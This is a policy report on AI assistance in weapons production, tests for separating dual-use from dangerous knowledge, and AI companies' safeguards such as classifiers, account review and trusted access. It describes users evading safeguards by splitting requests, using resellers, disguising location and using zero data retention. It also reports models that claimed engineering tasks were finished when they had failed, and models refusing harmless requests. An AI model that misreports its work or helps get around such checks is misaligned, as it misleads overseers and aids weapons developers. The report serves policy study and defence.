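# Oversight of AI in Weapons Production and the Limits of Controlling Dual-Use Design Assistance

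## How weapons are produced and where AI is used

Weapons makers follow roughly the same steps as the makers of cars or medical devices. This sequence, called the production pipeline, begins when someone sets out what the weapon must do. Engineers then design it, write its software and simulate its behaviour. Purchasing staff obtain parts and materials, a factory or workshop builds the weapon, and testers try it before it goes to the people who will use it.

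AI models can now help with several of these steps, mainly the ones that consist of text, code and calculation. Design assistance means help from an AI model with specifying, calculating, coding, simulating or troubleshooting an engineered product. Much of it is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications. For example, software that keeps a delivery drone steady in wind will also steady an armed drone.

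### Who makes weapons

Most weapons come from licensed manufacturers, which are companies and state bodies legally authorised to make them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, put planned spending on the costliest US weapon programmes at more than $2.4 trillion in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). Licensed manufacturers already have engineers, factories and test ranges, and officials check their work.

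Armed groups, and state programmes under sanctions or embargo, may have capable engineers too, but they cannot buy openly, so they rely on civilian goods. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025), in *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, give the example of DJI, the leading maker of commercial drones. The company publicly opposes any weaponisation of its products, but fighters have used them on a massive scale, especially in Ukraine.

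The remaining producers are individuals, working alone or in small groups, with little money, few machines and nobody to check their calculations. These categories of producer overlap. For example, a sanctioned state may own better factories than a licensed start-up.

### How producers get help from AI

A hosted service runs on computers that the AI company or its cloud partner controls. Users send requests over the internet, so the company can keep records, refuse requests and close accounts. It can also run a classifier, a separate model that labels requests or answers as permitted or forbidden so that the company can block or review them. Governments also use hosted services. The US Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, has a platform named GenAI.mil. According to the Department of War (2026), more than 1.6 million of its personnel used the platform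 in the first six months.

An open-weight model works differently. Anyone can download its parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model, and run it without the developer's servers or supervision. In 2023 this looked like a limited worry: according to The Ploughshares Monitor's *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023), a few companies controlled much of the technology, and armed groups would have trouble getting the hardware. The largest models still need expensive machines, but the gap in ability has narrowed. In tests for Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), open-weight models from China trailed the best closed ones and often still had worrying abilities. (Anthropic is the US company behind the Claude models, so it was testing its competitors.)

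Each specialised engineering tool does one kind of work, such as simulating airflow or optimising the shape of a part. Engineers relied on these tools long before chatbots existed, usually under a vendor's licence and often on their own machines. The three routes can also be combined. For example, an AI agent, which is a model that can operate software as well as answer questions, can prepare the input for a specialised tool, read the output and try again.

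Whichever route a producer takes, AI assistance matters to the extent that it lets them achieve more than they could with the other tools available to them. This gain is usually called uplift. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Uplift differs from capability, because a model can be very good at a task and still add almost nothing to a team that already does the task well.

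### From requirement to delivery

The requirement states what a weapon must do, and in a state programme it grows into hundreds of pages that must be consistent with one another. *Army AI prototypes speed up acquisition, enable faster capability delivery* (Christ, 2026) describes AI tools for some of this paperwork, which three US Army contracting centres began testing in January 2026. The tools can cut the preparation of a requirements package from weeks to hours, and staff then check the result. The article appears on the Army's own website, and the two contracts that an Army office had awarded with a prototype by then were for supplies. It is therefore evidence about purchasing documents, and offers little evidence about deciding what a new missile should do. GAO counts overly prescriptive requirements among the causes of delay in US programmes, and writing them faster will not fix that.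 An armed group building weapons for its own fighters can probably fit its requirement into a paragraph, so it gains little from these tools.

Design turns the requirement into shapes, dimensions and materials. Engineers draw the part in a computer-aided design (CAD) program and simulate the loads on it, often repeatedly. AI has advanced quickly in this work. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra redesign a magnesium stent, a tiny mesh tube that holds an artery open. About 1,650 adjustable values defined the stent's shape, and the model could run 15 simulations. It lowered the target measure of strain by 32%, for $19 in model fees. Tosca, a commercial shape optimiser, started from the same design and improved it by about a tenth before it stopped making progress. The part is medical, but redesigning a component so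 that it deforms without breaking is a general skill. People still had to define which values the model could change. The researchers also had people write the simulation set-up, because weaker models accept a wrong one and report success.

Results are much worse on complete engineering jobs. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models from mid-2026 on 306 tasks in professional engineering software. The best of them, Claude Opus 5, scored 44.7 out of 100. On tasks that required passing work from one program to another, only 6 of 168 runs succeeded. But when the models could choose their own software and order of work on four of those tasks, 13 of 28 runs succeeded, compared with none of 28 in the prescribed version. Apparently the models could often reach the engineering goal but failed when passing work between programs. The test did not include GPT-6 Astra, so today's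 best score is probably higher.

How the strongest models failed matters more for weapons work than the score does. They usually announced that they had finished when the part was wrong, which ended 74% of Opus 5's failed runs and 87% of those of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *Can It Actually Work?* (2026), a benchmark covering 46 families of mechanism, indicates that models good at producing 3D shapes are not necessarily good at producing mechanisms that function. *Mechanical Engineering Skills* (2026) notes that a wrong number in this field "can break a part". A licensed manufacturer's staff would probably catch such an error, but someone working alone may not discover it until the part fails.

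AI is better suited to software than to any other stage of weapons production, because code needs no workshop and can be tested quickly in a simulator. Anthropic had models write flight software for a simulated drone, fly it, read the flight data and revise the code within a fixed number of launches. Opus 5 hit a parked, brightly coloured vehicle on 80% of launches. Across all nine settings, which included moving and camouflaged vehicles, its hit rate was 20%, and no model was reliable in the hardest settings. The simulation was much simpler than the real world, but the models had no internet access and no human partner, so Anthropic treats the results as a lower bound. People who can write this kind of code have historically been scarce and expensive, so even partial success is significant for a group that has none.

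Procurement is the search for parts, materials and machines, and much of it is clerical work such as finding suppliers, comparing prices and drafting requests for quotes. AI agents already do this work well, but they cannot make a supplier ship an order or a customs officer clear a shipment. How much this limits them depends on what the weapon contains, since a seller of car chips, for example, has little reason to ask what an order is for. Some lawful producers now deliberately build with ordinary goods. Stone (2026), in *Defense startups raid auto and fracking sectors for parts*, reports that American start-ups are putting car chips and pipes made for fracking into weapons to deliver them faster and more cheaply.

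AI helps less with fabrication. A model can write instructions for a computer-controlled machine tool, but preparing parts for manufacture was the weakest area in the tests by Gao and colleagues, with no model scoring above 12.5 out of 100. A producer also still needs the machine, the metal and someone who can hear when a cut is going wrong. AI may help more inside an existing factory. Space Daily's *At a 140,000-square-foot plant in Long Beach* (2026) describes a Californian plant that uses AI agents and makes circuit boards for spacecraft and defence systems in weeks, where the same boards once took years. This is a trade outlet's account of one site, and it doesn't separate the effect of AI from the other effects of a new plant. Demand for such gains is strong. *Pressure mounts on US defense executives to boost weapons production* (Renshaw, 2026) reports that wars have used up large stocks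 of missiles and interceptors, and that arms executives are under pressure to raise output.

Testing shows whether the weapon works outside the computer. AI can read the data from a failed test and suggest causes, and it may take over some of the checking done on paper. The Defense Standardization Program's *Demystifying GenAI.mil for Standards Research* (2026) describes, as a future possibility, an agent that would compare a contractor's technical proposal with a military standard. Some engineers hope to replace part of physical testing with digital twins, computer models that are kept in step with a real system. In December 2025, GAO found that US testing policy for the two acquisition routes that receive the most money largely left out digital twins and the early involvement of testers. Anthropic concedes that nothing substitutes for hardware testing when something must work on a battlefield.

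At delivery, the weapon goes to its user, in some cases abroad under an export licence. Major US programmes now take over 12 years on average to deliver a capability, according to GAO, and the average is rising. Saving some weeks of paperwork would reduce that time very little. GAO attributes much of the delay to programmes that begin before their technology is ready, as 18 of the 40 that entered a supposedly rapid five-year route between 2018 and 2025 did. It also faults a linear way of working, in which officials fix the requirements at the start and develop hardware and software separately. GAO recommends short cycles of design, simulation and user feedback instead, and AI would probably help most in those cycles. Small producers who build for themselves already work more or less that way.

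### Who can observe the work

Each stage leaves traces in different places. An AI company sees only what passes through its hosted service. Suppliers see orders, and customs officers see declared goods at a border. Government inspectors can enter licensed sites and read the files. Large US programmes must also pass formal reviews before development and again before production. Intelligence services can intercept messages, photograph sites from above and recruit people inside, but they have the resources to follow only a limited number of programmes. An entry in the table means that the observer has some way to see the work, whether or not anyone is looking.

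| Stage | AI company | Supplier | Customs | Government inspector | Intelligence service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | If hosted | No | No | Licensed producers | Sometimes |
| Design | If hosted | Rarely | No | Licensed producers | Sometimes |
| Software and simulation | If hosted | Rarely | No | Licensed producers | Sometimes |
| Procurement | If hosted | Yes | Goods crossing a border | Licensed producers | Often |
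| Fabrication | Rarely | Makers of machines and materials | Imported machines and materials | Licensed sites | Sometimes |
| Testing | If the user brings the results to a hosted model | Rarely | No | Licensed producers | Often, when outdoors |
| Delivery | No | No | Exports | Licensed producers | Often |

Inspectors don't oversee unlicensed producers, and AI companies can't see what people do with open-weight models they run themselves. AI companies may also see almost nothing of secret state work on closed government networks. Before hosted AI, outsiders tended to learn about hidden programmes late. Anthropic points out that governments, United Nations panels and private investigators pieced them together from recovered hardware and public sources. An AI company can sometimes notice a hidden programme while the engineers are still writing code, and Anthropic found several weapons programmes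 on Claude in this way.

### Where control could sit

People who study the problem disagree about which of these observers should have the main responsibility. Some would make the AI company responsible for checking who its users are, watching for weapons work and blocking it. Others would use export law, with governments licensing access to capable models or their outputs much as they license the export of weapon designs. A third group would focus on materials, machines and tests, because they consider a design harmless until someone builds it. A fourth would place control inside the licensed arms manufacturer, where engineers, managers and government inspectors would answer for how AI contributes to each weapon.

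## How dual-use knowledge differs from dangerous knowledge

Dangerous knowledge is specific and complete enough to bring someone materially closer to a working weapon. Not all dual-use knowledge meets that standard, but the two categories overlap because a fact about a virus may help a vaccine developer and a weapon maker equally. The term "dual-use" has no single meaning. The policy brief *Double-edged tech*, from the Centre for Future Generations, uses the civilian-and-military definition from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among 42 countries. It notes that US rules on pathogen research have used the term more broadly, for work that could affect public health, crops or the environment as well as national security.

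Boulanin and colleagues judge that many, if not most, peaceful applications of AI can also be used to cause harm, and the same is probably true of most engineering, so calling something dual-use doesn't settle whether to restrict it. Dual-use and dangerous knowledge differ in degree, and judges, regulators and AI companies have used various combinations of six tests to measure the difference.

### Six tests

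The most obvious way to distinguish dual-use knowledge from dangerous knowledge is by how specific it is to a weapon. A method for aiming a missile is far more specific than a formula for air resistance, which applies to everything that flies.

Completeness is how much the person no longer has to work out. A drawing with every dimension on it leaves less to do than a sketch. Closeness to a working device, by contrast, depends on who is asking. A small correction to a calculation is useless to a beginner, but it may be all that a team with a nearly finished rocket still needs.

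Availability matters because refusing to explain something achieves little if people can find it in an ordinary library. The more severe the possible harm, the more strictly the other tests should be applied. Restricting help with even a small step towards a weapon that could destroy a city may be justified, though the same restriction would be absurd for a rifle part.

The last test is what civilian benefit a restriction would destroy, which can be hard to apply in biology. Anthropic describes a grant application, drafted with Claude, to find genes that help orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. That knowledge is as useful for weakening a virus as for preserving or strengthening it. The application was explicitly about weakening, and Anthropic's classifiers let it through. Anthropic later found that the request had come from a covert reseller with more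 than a dozen customers.

### From a textbook answer to a strike mission

Flight-control software for a small drone shows how the tests work together. In the table, one user asks for progressively more help.

| Request | Specific to a weapon? | Complete? | Available elsewhere? | Close to a working weapon? | Possible harm | Civilian benefit lost by refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain how a drone stays level | No | Outline only | Yes, in textbooks | No | Very low | High |
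| Write software for the user's own drone | No | Yes, for flying | Mostly, as open-source code | No | Low | High |
| Make the drone follow a vehicle | No | Yes, for following | Partly | Somewhat | Moderate | Some, such as filming |
| Make it strike the vehicle with an explosive | Yes | Mostly | Rarely | Yes | Deaths | Almost none |
| Find out why a test strike failed | Yes | Fills a remaining gap | No | Very | Deaths | Almost none |

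Working software differs from an explanation mainly in being more complete. Software that follows a vehicle brings the user closer to a weapon and raises the possible harm, although film crews want the same capability. Mentioning an explosive changes the request's specificity, possible harm and civilian benefit, yet much of the software can stay the same. If the user doesn't mention the explosive, the request looks like one from a film crew.

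The user could have looked up everything before the failed test, but no textbook or website explains why this particular drone missed.

### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either causes harm or enables someone to cause it. He distinguishes several types. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as a weapon blueprint or the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details, such as the idea that splitting atoms could power a bomb. An attention hazard arises when someone points to information that is already public and so shows others that it matters.

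Bostrom's concept of an information hazard is broad enough to include embarrassing facts and spoiled film endings, so calling something an information hazard is not by itself a reason to restrict it. But the attention hazard is a useful addition to the six tests, because the availability test alone would not cover it.

### The "born secret" rule

The US Atomic Energy Act classifies information almost entirely by subject. Its Restricted Data category covers all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing nuclear material, and using that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified the data. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is classified from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never seen a government document.

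Of the tests, the definition relies almost entirely on specificity. It makes no exception for rough ideas or published information. The ban on disclosure is narrower because it applies only when there is reason to believe that the data will be used to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In spring 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, which designs US nuclear weapons, began the Nth Country Experiment to find out how far public knowledge would take a newcomer. The "Nth country" was whichever state might next build a bomb. The laboratory asked two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear explosive with a militarily significant yield using only unclassified literature. Robert Selden joined them a year later. None of the three had training in weapons physics.

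*Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) describes the experiment's rules. The physicists could ask laboratory staff for calculations or experiments. The staff could also use only open techniques, and they never volunteered anything. All questions and answers were in writing, so that nobody could give anything away through facial expressions. The project took about three person-years, almost half of which went on reports and other documentation.

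The design passed a hypothetical test in April 1967. Dobson later recalled that James Frank, a Livermore weapons designer, put the explosion in the same range as the one at Hiroshima, according to the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that published the declassified papers.

Nobody built the device. The laboratory had deliberately excluded engineering, fabrication and the production of nuclear material, which it considered the first major technical problem. According to the project's papers, a typical plant for the material would cost $60 million to build and about $10 million a year to run, with several hundred staff. Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have produced the design, because these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. The experiment is good evidence that capable people can produce a credible design on paper from public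 sources, but it doesn't show how many of them could have built the device, which also takes tacit knowledge, or skill learned by practice.

Under the born-secret rule, the physicists needed security clearances before they began, because without them they would not have been allowed to see their own designs. Their briefing was classified Secret even though it drew only on unclassified sources. When the Department of Energy eventually released the reports, its reviewers blacked out the list of public sources.

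### United States v. The Progressive

In 1979, *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said it contained only public information. The government said that some of it was not public, and argued that even public information can become dangerous when someone combines it.

The judge, Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, issued a preliminary injunction against the technical parts of the article in March. To Warren's knowledge, no American court had ever stopped a publication in this way before. Warren's reasoning covers nearly all of the tests:

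- The article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb requires a large, sophisticated industry. It could still help a medium-sized country move faster by sparing it blind alleys. Warren recalled that French physicists in the late 1930s overlooked a seemingly elementary point about chain reactions, and that no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year.
- The defendants argued that any diligent seeker could find the information. Warren replied that Morland had needed skill to recognise what was relevant and to ask the right questions, and that only five countries had the bomb some 26 years after the first American test.
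- On severity, a mistake against the magazine would seriously damage press freedom, but a mistake against the government could contribute to nuclear war, which nobody could undo.
- Warren saw no plausible reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. The magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, thought publication would benefit the country by showing that secrecy didn't protect it.

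In June, the defendants asked Warren to lift the injunction. By then it had emerged that a declassification error had left two government reports on open shelves at the Los Alamos library for several years, and newspapers had begun printing parts of the story. Warren refused. One of the reports contained all the key concepts, but he could not tell whether foreign scientists or intelligence agents had obtained them. The newspaper articles were speculative, and he saw a marked difference between listing many ideas that might matter and specifying the few that do.

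The injunction soon became pointless. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* recounts how physicists at the Argonne National Laboratory sent a senator a letter identifying published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified the letter, and seven newspapers then printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, disclosed the secret in a letter to another senator. One newspaper published Hansen's letter, and several others threatened to do so. The government gave up, an appeals court vacated the injunction, and the magazine ran the article in November 1979.

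The government had therefore gained a few months' delay at most. It may also have created an attention hazard, because the lawsuit signalled that Morland had got something right. People still cite Warren's opinion, but it is weak authority because the case ended before a higher court decided whether the injunction was lawful.

### The compilation problem

The Livermore designers and Morland both ran into the compilation problem, in which public pieces of information that are harmless on their own can become sensitive once someone selects and combines them. Selecting the pieces may well matter more than combining them. A good technical library holds thousands of pages on physics and explosives, most of them irrelevant to any particular weapon. A short list of the relevant pages lets a reader skip the rest, which is presumably why the reviewers blacked out the Livermore bibliography. Dobson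 and colleagues recalled that coming up with the right questions was a major part of the work.

Compilations are hard to control. Restricting the individual pieces of information would close off a great deal of ordinary science, so only the compilation itself can reasonably be kept secret. But anyone with enough skill can make another one, as the Argonne physicists did.

People can also hide a weapons programme by keeping its pieces apart. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research. Similarly, Anthropic caught a Russian buyer using Claude to obtain goods for defence customers, and each request for a quote or a supplier looked mundane.

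### Research of concern

US policy on the life sciences has given more weight to severity and civilian benefit than the atomic rules do. From 2012 the government ran a policy on "dual-use research of concern", which it revised several times. The last revision was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it, but a new executive order intervened and the National Institutes of Health withdrew its implementation notice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

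The replacement is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the older rules centred on a limited list of pathogens, while the new policy focuses on the potential consequences of the research.

The policy bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. To count, the work has to seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent spread more easily or resist treatment, and be capable of causing significant negative consequences for society. An independent body reviews borderline projects. For these, experts in the field would have to expect a bad outcome with a non-trivial likelihood, not just consider it technically possible. Reviewers should also weigh the benefit of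 work that contributes to medical countermeasures.

The policy lists an "information hazard" among the possible negative consequences of research but never defines it, so researchers who must certify their own proposals have to guess how much weight to give the knowledge alone. It does not restrict purely computational research, even when that research designs new forms of biological agents, unless the project involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. Otherwise, restrictions begin when a proposal includes plans to create or modify the agent. This is nearly the opposite of the born-secret rule, under which a design is secret before anyone builds anything.

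The policy is also a condition on public funding and doesn't ban privately funded work. The government concedes that such a ban would take new legislation. Funding agencies had until mid-November to tell institutions how to apply the policy. There is dispute over whether it gives enough weight to civilian benefit. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that infectious disease and biosafety experts fear the policy will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

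### What AI changes

An AI model can select, combine and adapt public knowledge on request. The Livermore physicists had to work out what to ask before they could make much progress, whereas someone with a model can start with a vague question and use the model to find better ones.

Adapting the answer to the user may matter even more. Anthropic found that a group in northern Yemen had used Claude to fit an open-source autopilot onto a phone-class computer for a guided rocket. After a field test apparently failed, the group returned to Claude within hours to work out why. The autopilot was already public, and the group wanted help making it work on their rocket.

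The availability test asks whether information is already public. It is weaker when a model tailors its answer to the user, because the facts in the answer are nearly always public but the tailored answer nearly always isn't. It is more useful to ask how much uplift the model gave the user, for instance in time saved.

The law may already treat some AI answers as compilations. *AI “Born Secret”?*, from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), argues that nuclear information which a model synthesises from public sources would very likely count as Restricted Data. This is a plausible reading of the Atomic Energy Act's wording, but it relies on the Progressive case, where the injunction didn't survive. The Act also does not cover a drone's autopilot.

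A common reply to concerns about AI design assistance is that experts and search engines already provided the same help. This reply has considerable merit. In the 1960s, three newcomers to weapons design produced a credible bomb design on paper, and in the 1970s a Princeton student, John Aristotle Phillips, wrote a term paper on bomb design from public information. Search engines later made this kind of research much faster.

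But the reply is more convincing about whether compilation was possible than about how many people could do it. Frank doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded. Experts are scarce, and they can refuse to help or call the police. Search engines mostly find pages that other people wrote for other purposes, and the reader still has to choose among them and adapt them to the task. Because models often report success when they have failed, the people who gain most are probably those with enough training to catch the errors but not enough to have done the work alone.

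## The case for control by AI companies

With a hosted model, only the AI company sees the user's requests. It may therefore be the only outsider able to notice a weapons project before anyone orders parts.

The company can also act faster than anyone else. It can check a request while the model is still answering and stop the answer within seconds, without a warrant or a licensing decision, wherever the user lives. Anthropic could close the accounts of the group in northern Yemen that was developing guided rockets, even though no Western inspector could have visited the group.

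The Yemeni group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in place of software engineers, and assigned separate copies to write code, do research and review the code. Human engineers could have refused the work or reported it. An AI model is unlikely to do either unless its developer builds in an equivalent safeguard, and only the developer can do that for a hosted model.

AI companies can also rewrite their rules quickly. Anthropic published its weapons cases in September 2026, and a new version of its usage policy took effect on 12 November, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, which tracks changes to the text. OpenAI announced its own revision on 21 October and put it into effect a month later. Few legislatures work that fast. But a company can loosen its rules just as quickly, and the public has no vote on the change.

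None of this applies to open-weight models once people have downloaded them.

### What each safeguard can see

Companies combine several safeguards because each misses something. Some work on a single request and need no stored data, while others require the company to keep conversations for weeks or months.

| Layer | What it covers | What it misses | Conversations the company must keep |
|---|---|---|---|
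| Usage policy | Sets the rules; detects nothing | Anyone who ignores it | None |
| Trained refusal | The current conversation | Purposes the user doesn't mention | None |
| Classifier | Each request and answer | Weapons work that looks civilian | None to block; flagged ones for later review |
| Account review | Patterns across many sessions | Work on other accounts or other companies' models | Weeks or months |
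| Identity and location checks | Name, payment and network details | People behind resellers or false identities | None, only account records |
| Trusted access | The organisation and its stated purpose | Dishonest insiders | Depends on the programme |
| Ban | Accounts the company can link to the user | New accounts, and work the user has saved | Evidence for the decision |
| Shared findings | Activity across several companies | Companies that take no part | Enough to support the warning |

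The usage policy gives the company grounds to act when another layer of control finds misuse. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans developing, producing, modifying, designing or testing weapons. It also explicitly bans software for targeting and fire control, and attaching weapons to drones. The version in force in April had a more general ban on developing "weaponization and delivery processes", according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026).

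OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) ban weapons development, procurement and use in a single line that covers conventional weapons as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) ones. Their ban on procuring conventional weapons is broader than Anthropic's, which covers illegal purchases and the evasion of controls such as export licences.

Google's rules are less specific. Its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans content that facilitates terrorism or illegal activity, and its *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* list guides for building weapons among the answers the chatbot should avoid. It is unclear how these rules apply to a lawful arms manufacturer. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) names four areas of severe risk (CBRN, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation), and conventional weapons are not among them.

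Both Anthropic and OpenAI allow exceptions. Anthropic may write different restrictions into contracts with government customers, and OpenAI can decide case by case whether to approve a particular partner and use. Anthropic's policy doesn't exclude any industry, so an arms manufacturer can use Claude for payroll.

Developers train models to decline some requests, and this trained refusal works well when people say openly what they want. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on an older Anthropic model, reports that the model scored 99.78% on a test of clearly harmful requests. The model also refused 0.23% of harmless requests on sensitive topics, up from 0.13% for Opus 4.1, and chemical weapons were among the topics where it did this most.

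Refusal is less reliable when the purpose is hidden, because a model can judge a request only from the information it is given. Anthropic found that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian developer of hacking tools, but its safeguards were less consistent when the same user divided the work into smaller tasks.

A classifier gives the company a second judgement from a separate model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* describes classifiers that monitor both requests and answers. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of harmful and harmless conversations about CBRN weapons. They block only a narrow class of content and are not meant to suppress single facts that are easy to find, such as a chemical formula. Of the six tests, they concentrate on completeness and severity.

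Classifiers that block in real time have to be quick, so Anthropic also runs more powerful ones afterwards to look for signs that someone got past the first set. These later classifiers require stored conversations.

### The nuclear classifier

Nuclear weapons present an AI company with an unusual difficulty, because its staff generally may not see the information that would tell them which answers are dangerous. The government has that information but can't read the company's customer conversations. In 2024, Anthropic began working on this with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. They built a classifier without exchanging classified information or user data:

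1. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment, which means that they deliberately tried to get dangerous answers out of it.
2. NNSA drew on this work to compile a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons development from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it.
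3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that labels conversations in real time.
4. Using example prompts from NNSA, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial test prompts, some worrying and some harmless. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the labels. The two sides then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (21 August 2025) reported that the classifier detected 94.8% of the nuclear weapons prompts in the test and passed the other 5.2% as benign. The classifier did not label any harmless prompts as harmful, and 96.2% of its labels were correct overall.

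The absence of false positives in the test is only weak evidence that they are rare. The only errors were missed harmful prompts, which made up 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of the prompts must have been harmful (3.8 divided by 5.2). Anthropic says only that there were hundreds of prompts. If there were 400, about 108 were harmless, and finding no errors among 108 cases is compatible with a true false-positive rate of almost 3% at the 95% confidence level. Real users are overwhelmingly harmless, so even a much lower rate could produce many false alarms.

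The test was also fairly easy because the same NNSA material guided both how the classifier was built and how the test prompts were written. Someone hiding a real weapons programme would not choose questions to match that material.

Anthropic then deployed the classifier on a percentage of real Claude traffic and found that real conversations were more complex and surprising than the artificial ones. During a period of tension in the Middle East, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, had enough context to identify these false positives as harmless.

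The classifier also flagged worrying prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who didn't know that the company had deployed it. This is better evidence than the artificial test, because they hadn't written their prompts to test the classifier. But they were employees imitating attackers, and the example doesn't show how many real attackers the classifier would miss.

Anthropic offered to share the method through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies, so that others could build similar classifiers with NNSA. The method will probably transfer best to subjects like this one, where a single government agency knows what to look for and the dangerous part has few civilian uses, conditions that most engineering doesn't meet.

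### The weapons and explosives classifiers

In September 2026, Anthropic announced new classifiers to detect and block work on high-yield explosives and weapons development. It introduced the weapons classifiers after finding misuse of Claude in this area, including the drone and missile software described in its cases.

Anthropic announced its classifiers for explosives and flight software without a detection rate or a false-positive rate, so nobody outside the company can compare them with the nuclear classifier. Anthropic concedes that they "will be imperfect", because the underlying engineering skills are dual-use, but argues that starting with an imperfect classifier and improving it is better than leaving the risk unaddressed. This argument is persuasive for explosives, but its strength for flight software depends on how many civilian engineers the classifier blocks.

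Anthropic has been more pessimistic about classifiers in biology. Its biological classifier is designed to keep novices away from known weapons that could be catastrophic, so it mostly let two research projects on venoms and toxins continue. The projects involved new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. Anthropic concluded that in such cases a classifier can't reliably identify the user's intent, and so can't allow the benefit while preventing the harm. The same reasoning seems to apply to much of aerospace engineering. If the text of a request doesn't show what the user intends, the company has to look at what else the user has been doing, or find out who the user is.

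### Account review and the privacy objection

Reviewing an account over time can reveal a project that no single conversation would. The weapons developers that Anthropic caught had split their work across many sessions, which Anthropic's investigators had to connect. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes using both automated systems and human review to detect misuse. Google (2026) adds that it examines usage logs and follows signals from social media and trusted partners.

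A company can look for patterns in past conversations only if it still has them. *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy (now Usage Policy)* gave Anthropic's default retention period as 30 days, though the company has since changed its consumer terms. Thirty days would be enough to investigate a sudden burst of activity, but a weapons project can last for years. Some services run under zero data retention, which means the company doesn't store the conversations. A real-time classifier can still protect such a service, but nobody can look for patterns later. Anthropic found that one platform, which served virologists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, had used zero data retention to hide what the virologists were asking.

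The obvious objection is that this is private surveillance. To find a few weapons projects, a company has to look through the work of many people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic recently searched 30 days of activity connected with state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. In many countries, the police would need a warrant for a comparable search. Engineers also have commercial reasons to object, since their conversations may contain trade secrets and designs not yet patented.

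Supporters of monitoring can point to banks, which monitor their customers' transactions for signs of money laundering. But banks do this under laws that specify what they must look for, and regulators supervise them. AI companies largely decide for themselves what to look for, how long to keep the data and whom to tell.

The objection is much stronger against account review than against real-time classifiers, which can block a request without storing it. Companies could reduce the intrusion by letting staff read only what an automated system has flagged, and by deleting everything else on a fixed date. They could also reserve zero data retention for customers whose identity and purpose they have checked. That wouldn't satisfy people who object to any monitoring, but it would give honest businesses a private service and make it harder for covert resellers to get one.

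### Identity checks and trusted access

The simplest checks are on users' location and payment. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in some countries, and it can see which network a user connects from. Determined users get around these checks. Anthropic found weapons developers who had disguised their location, and resellers who passed on requests from customers it had never approved.

Anthropic has sometimes been able to ban users for their location when the content of their work did not give it grounds to. It closed the accounts behind the venom and toxin projects for breaking its regional restrictions, after its classifier had let most of the work through. Regional restrictions make enforcement easier, but they also exclude people with no connection to weapons work, and they don't stop weapons developers in permitted countries.

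Trusted access is more precise because the company opens restricted capabilities only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to prove their identity and their connection to an organisation, and their research must fit that organisation's mission. The terms also cover channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders and a named person who oversees access. The customer must tell OpenAI about any suspected misuse within 24 hours. This moves part of the monitoring to the customer, so OpenAI doesn't have to read everything.

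OpenAI is more selective with its specialised models. It offered a life sciences model launched in April 2026 only to selected business customers, Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported. Its cybersecurity programme, announced in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), also accepts individuals. They must pass a government ID check and, since September, log in with a hardware-backed passkey, a login credential tied to a physical device. Those who don't are moved back to the standard level of access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Identity checks make a verified account valuable to anyone who can steal or borrow it, a weakness the passkey addresses.

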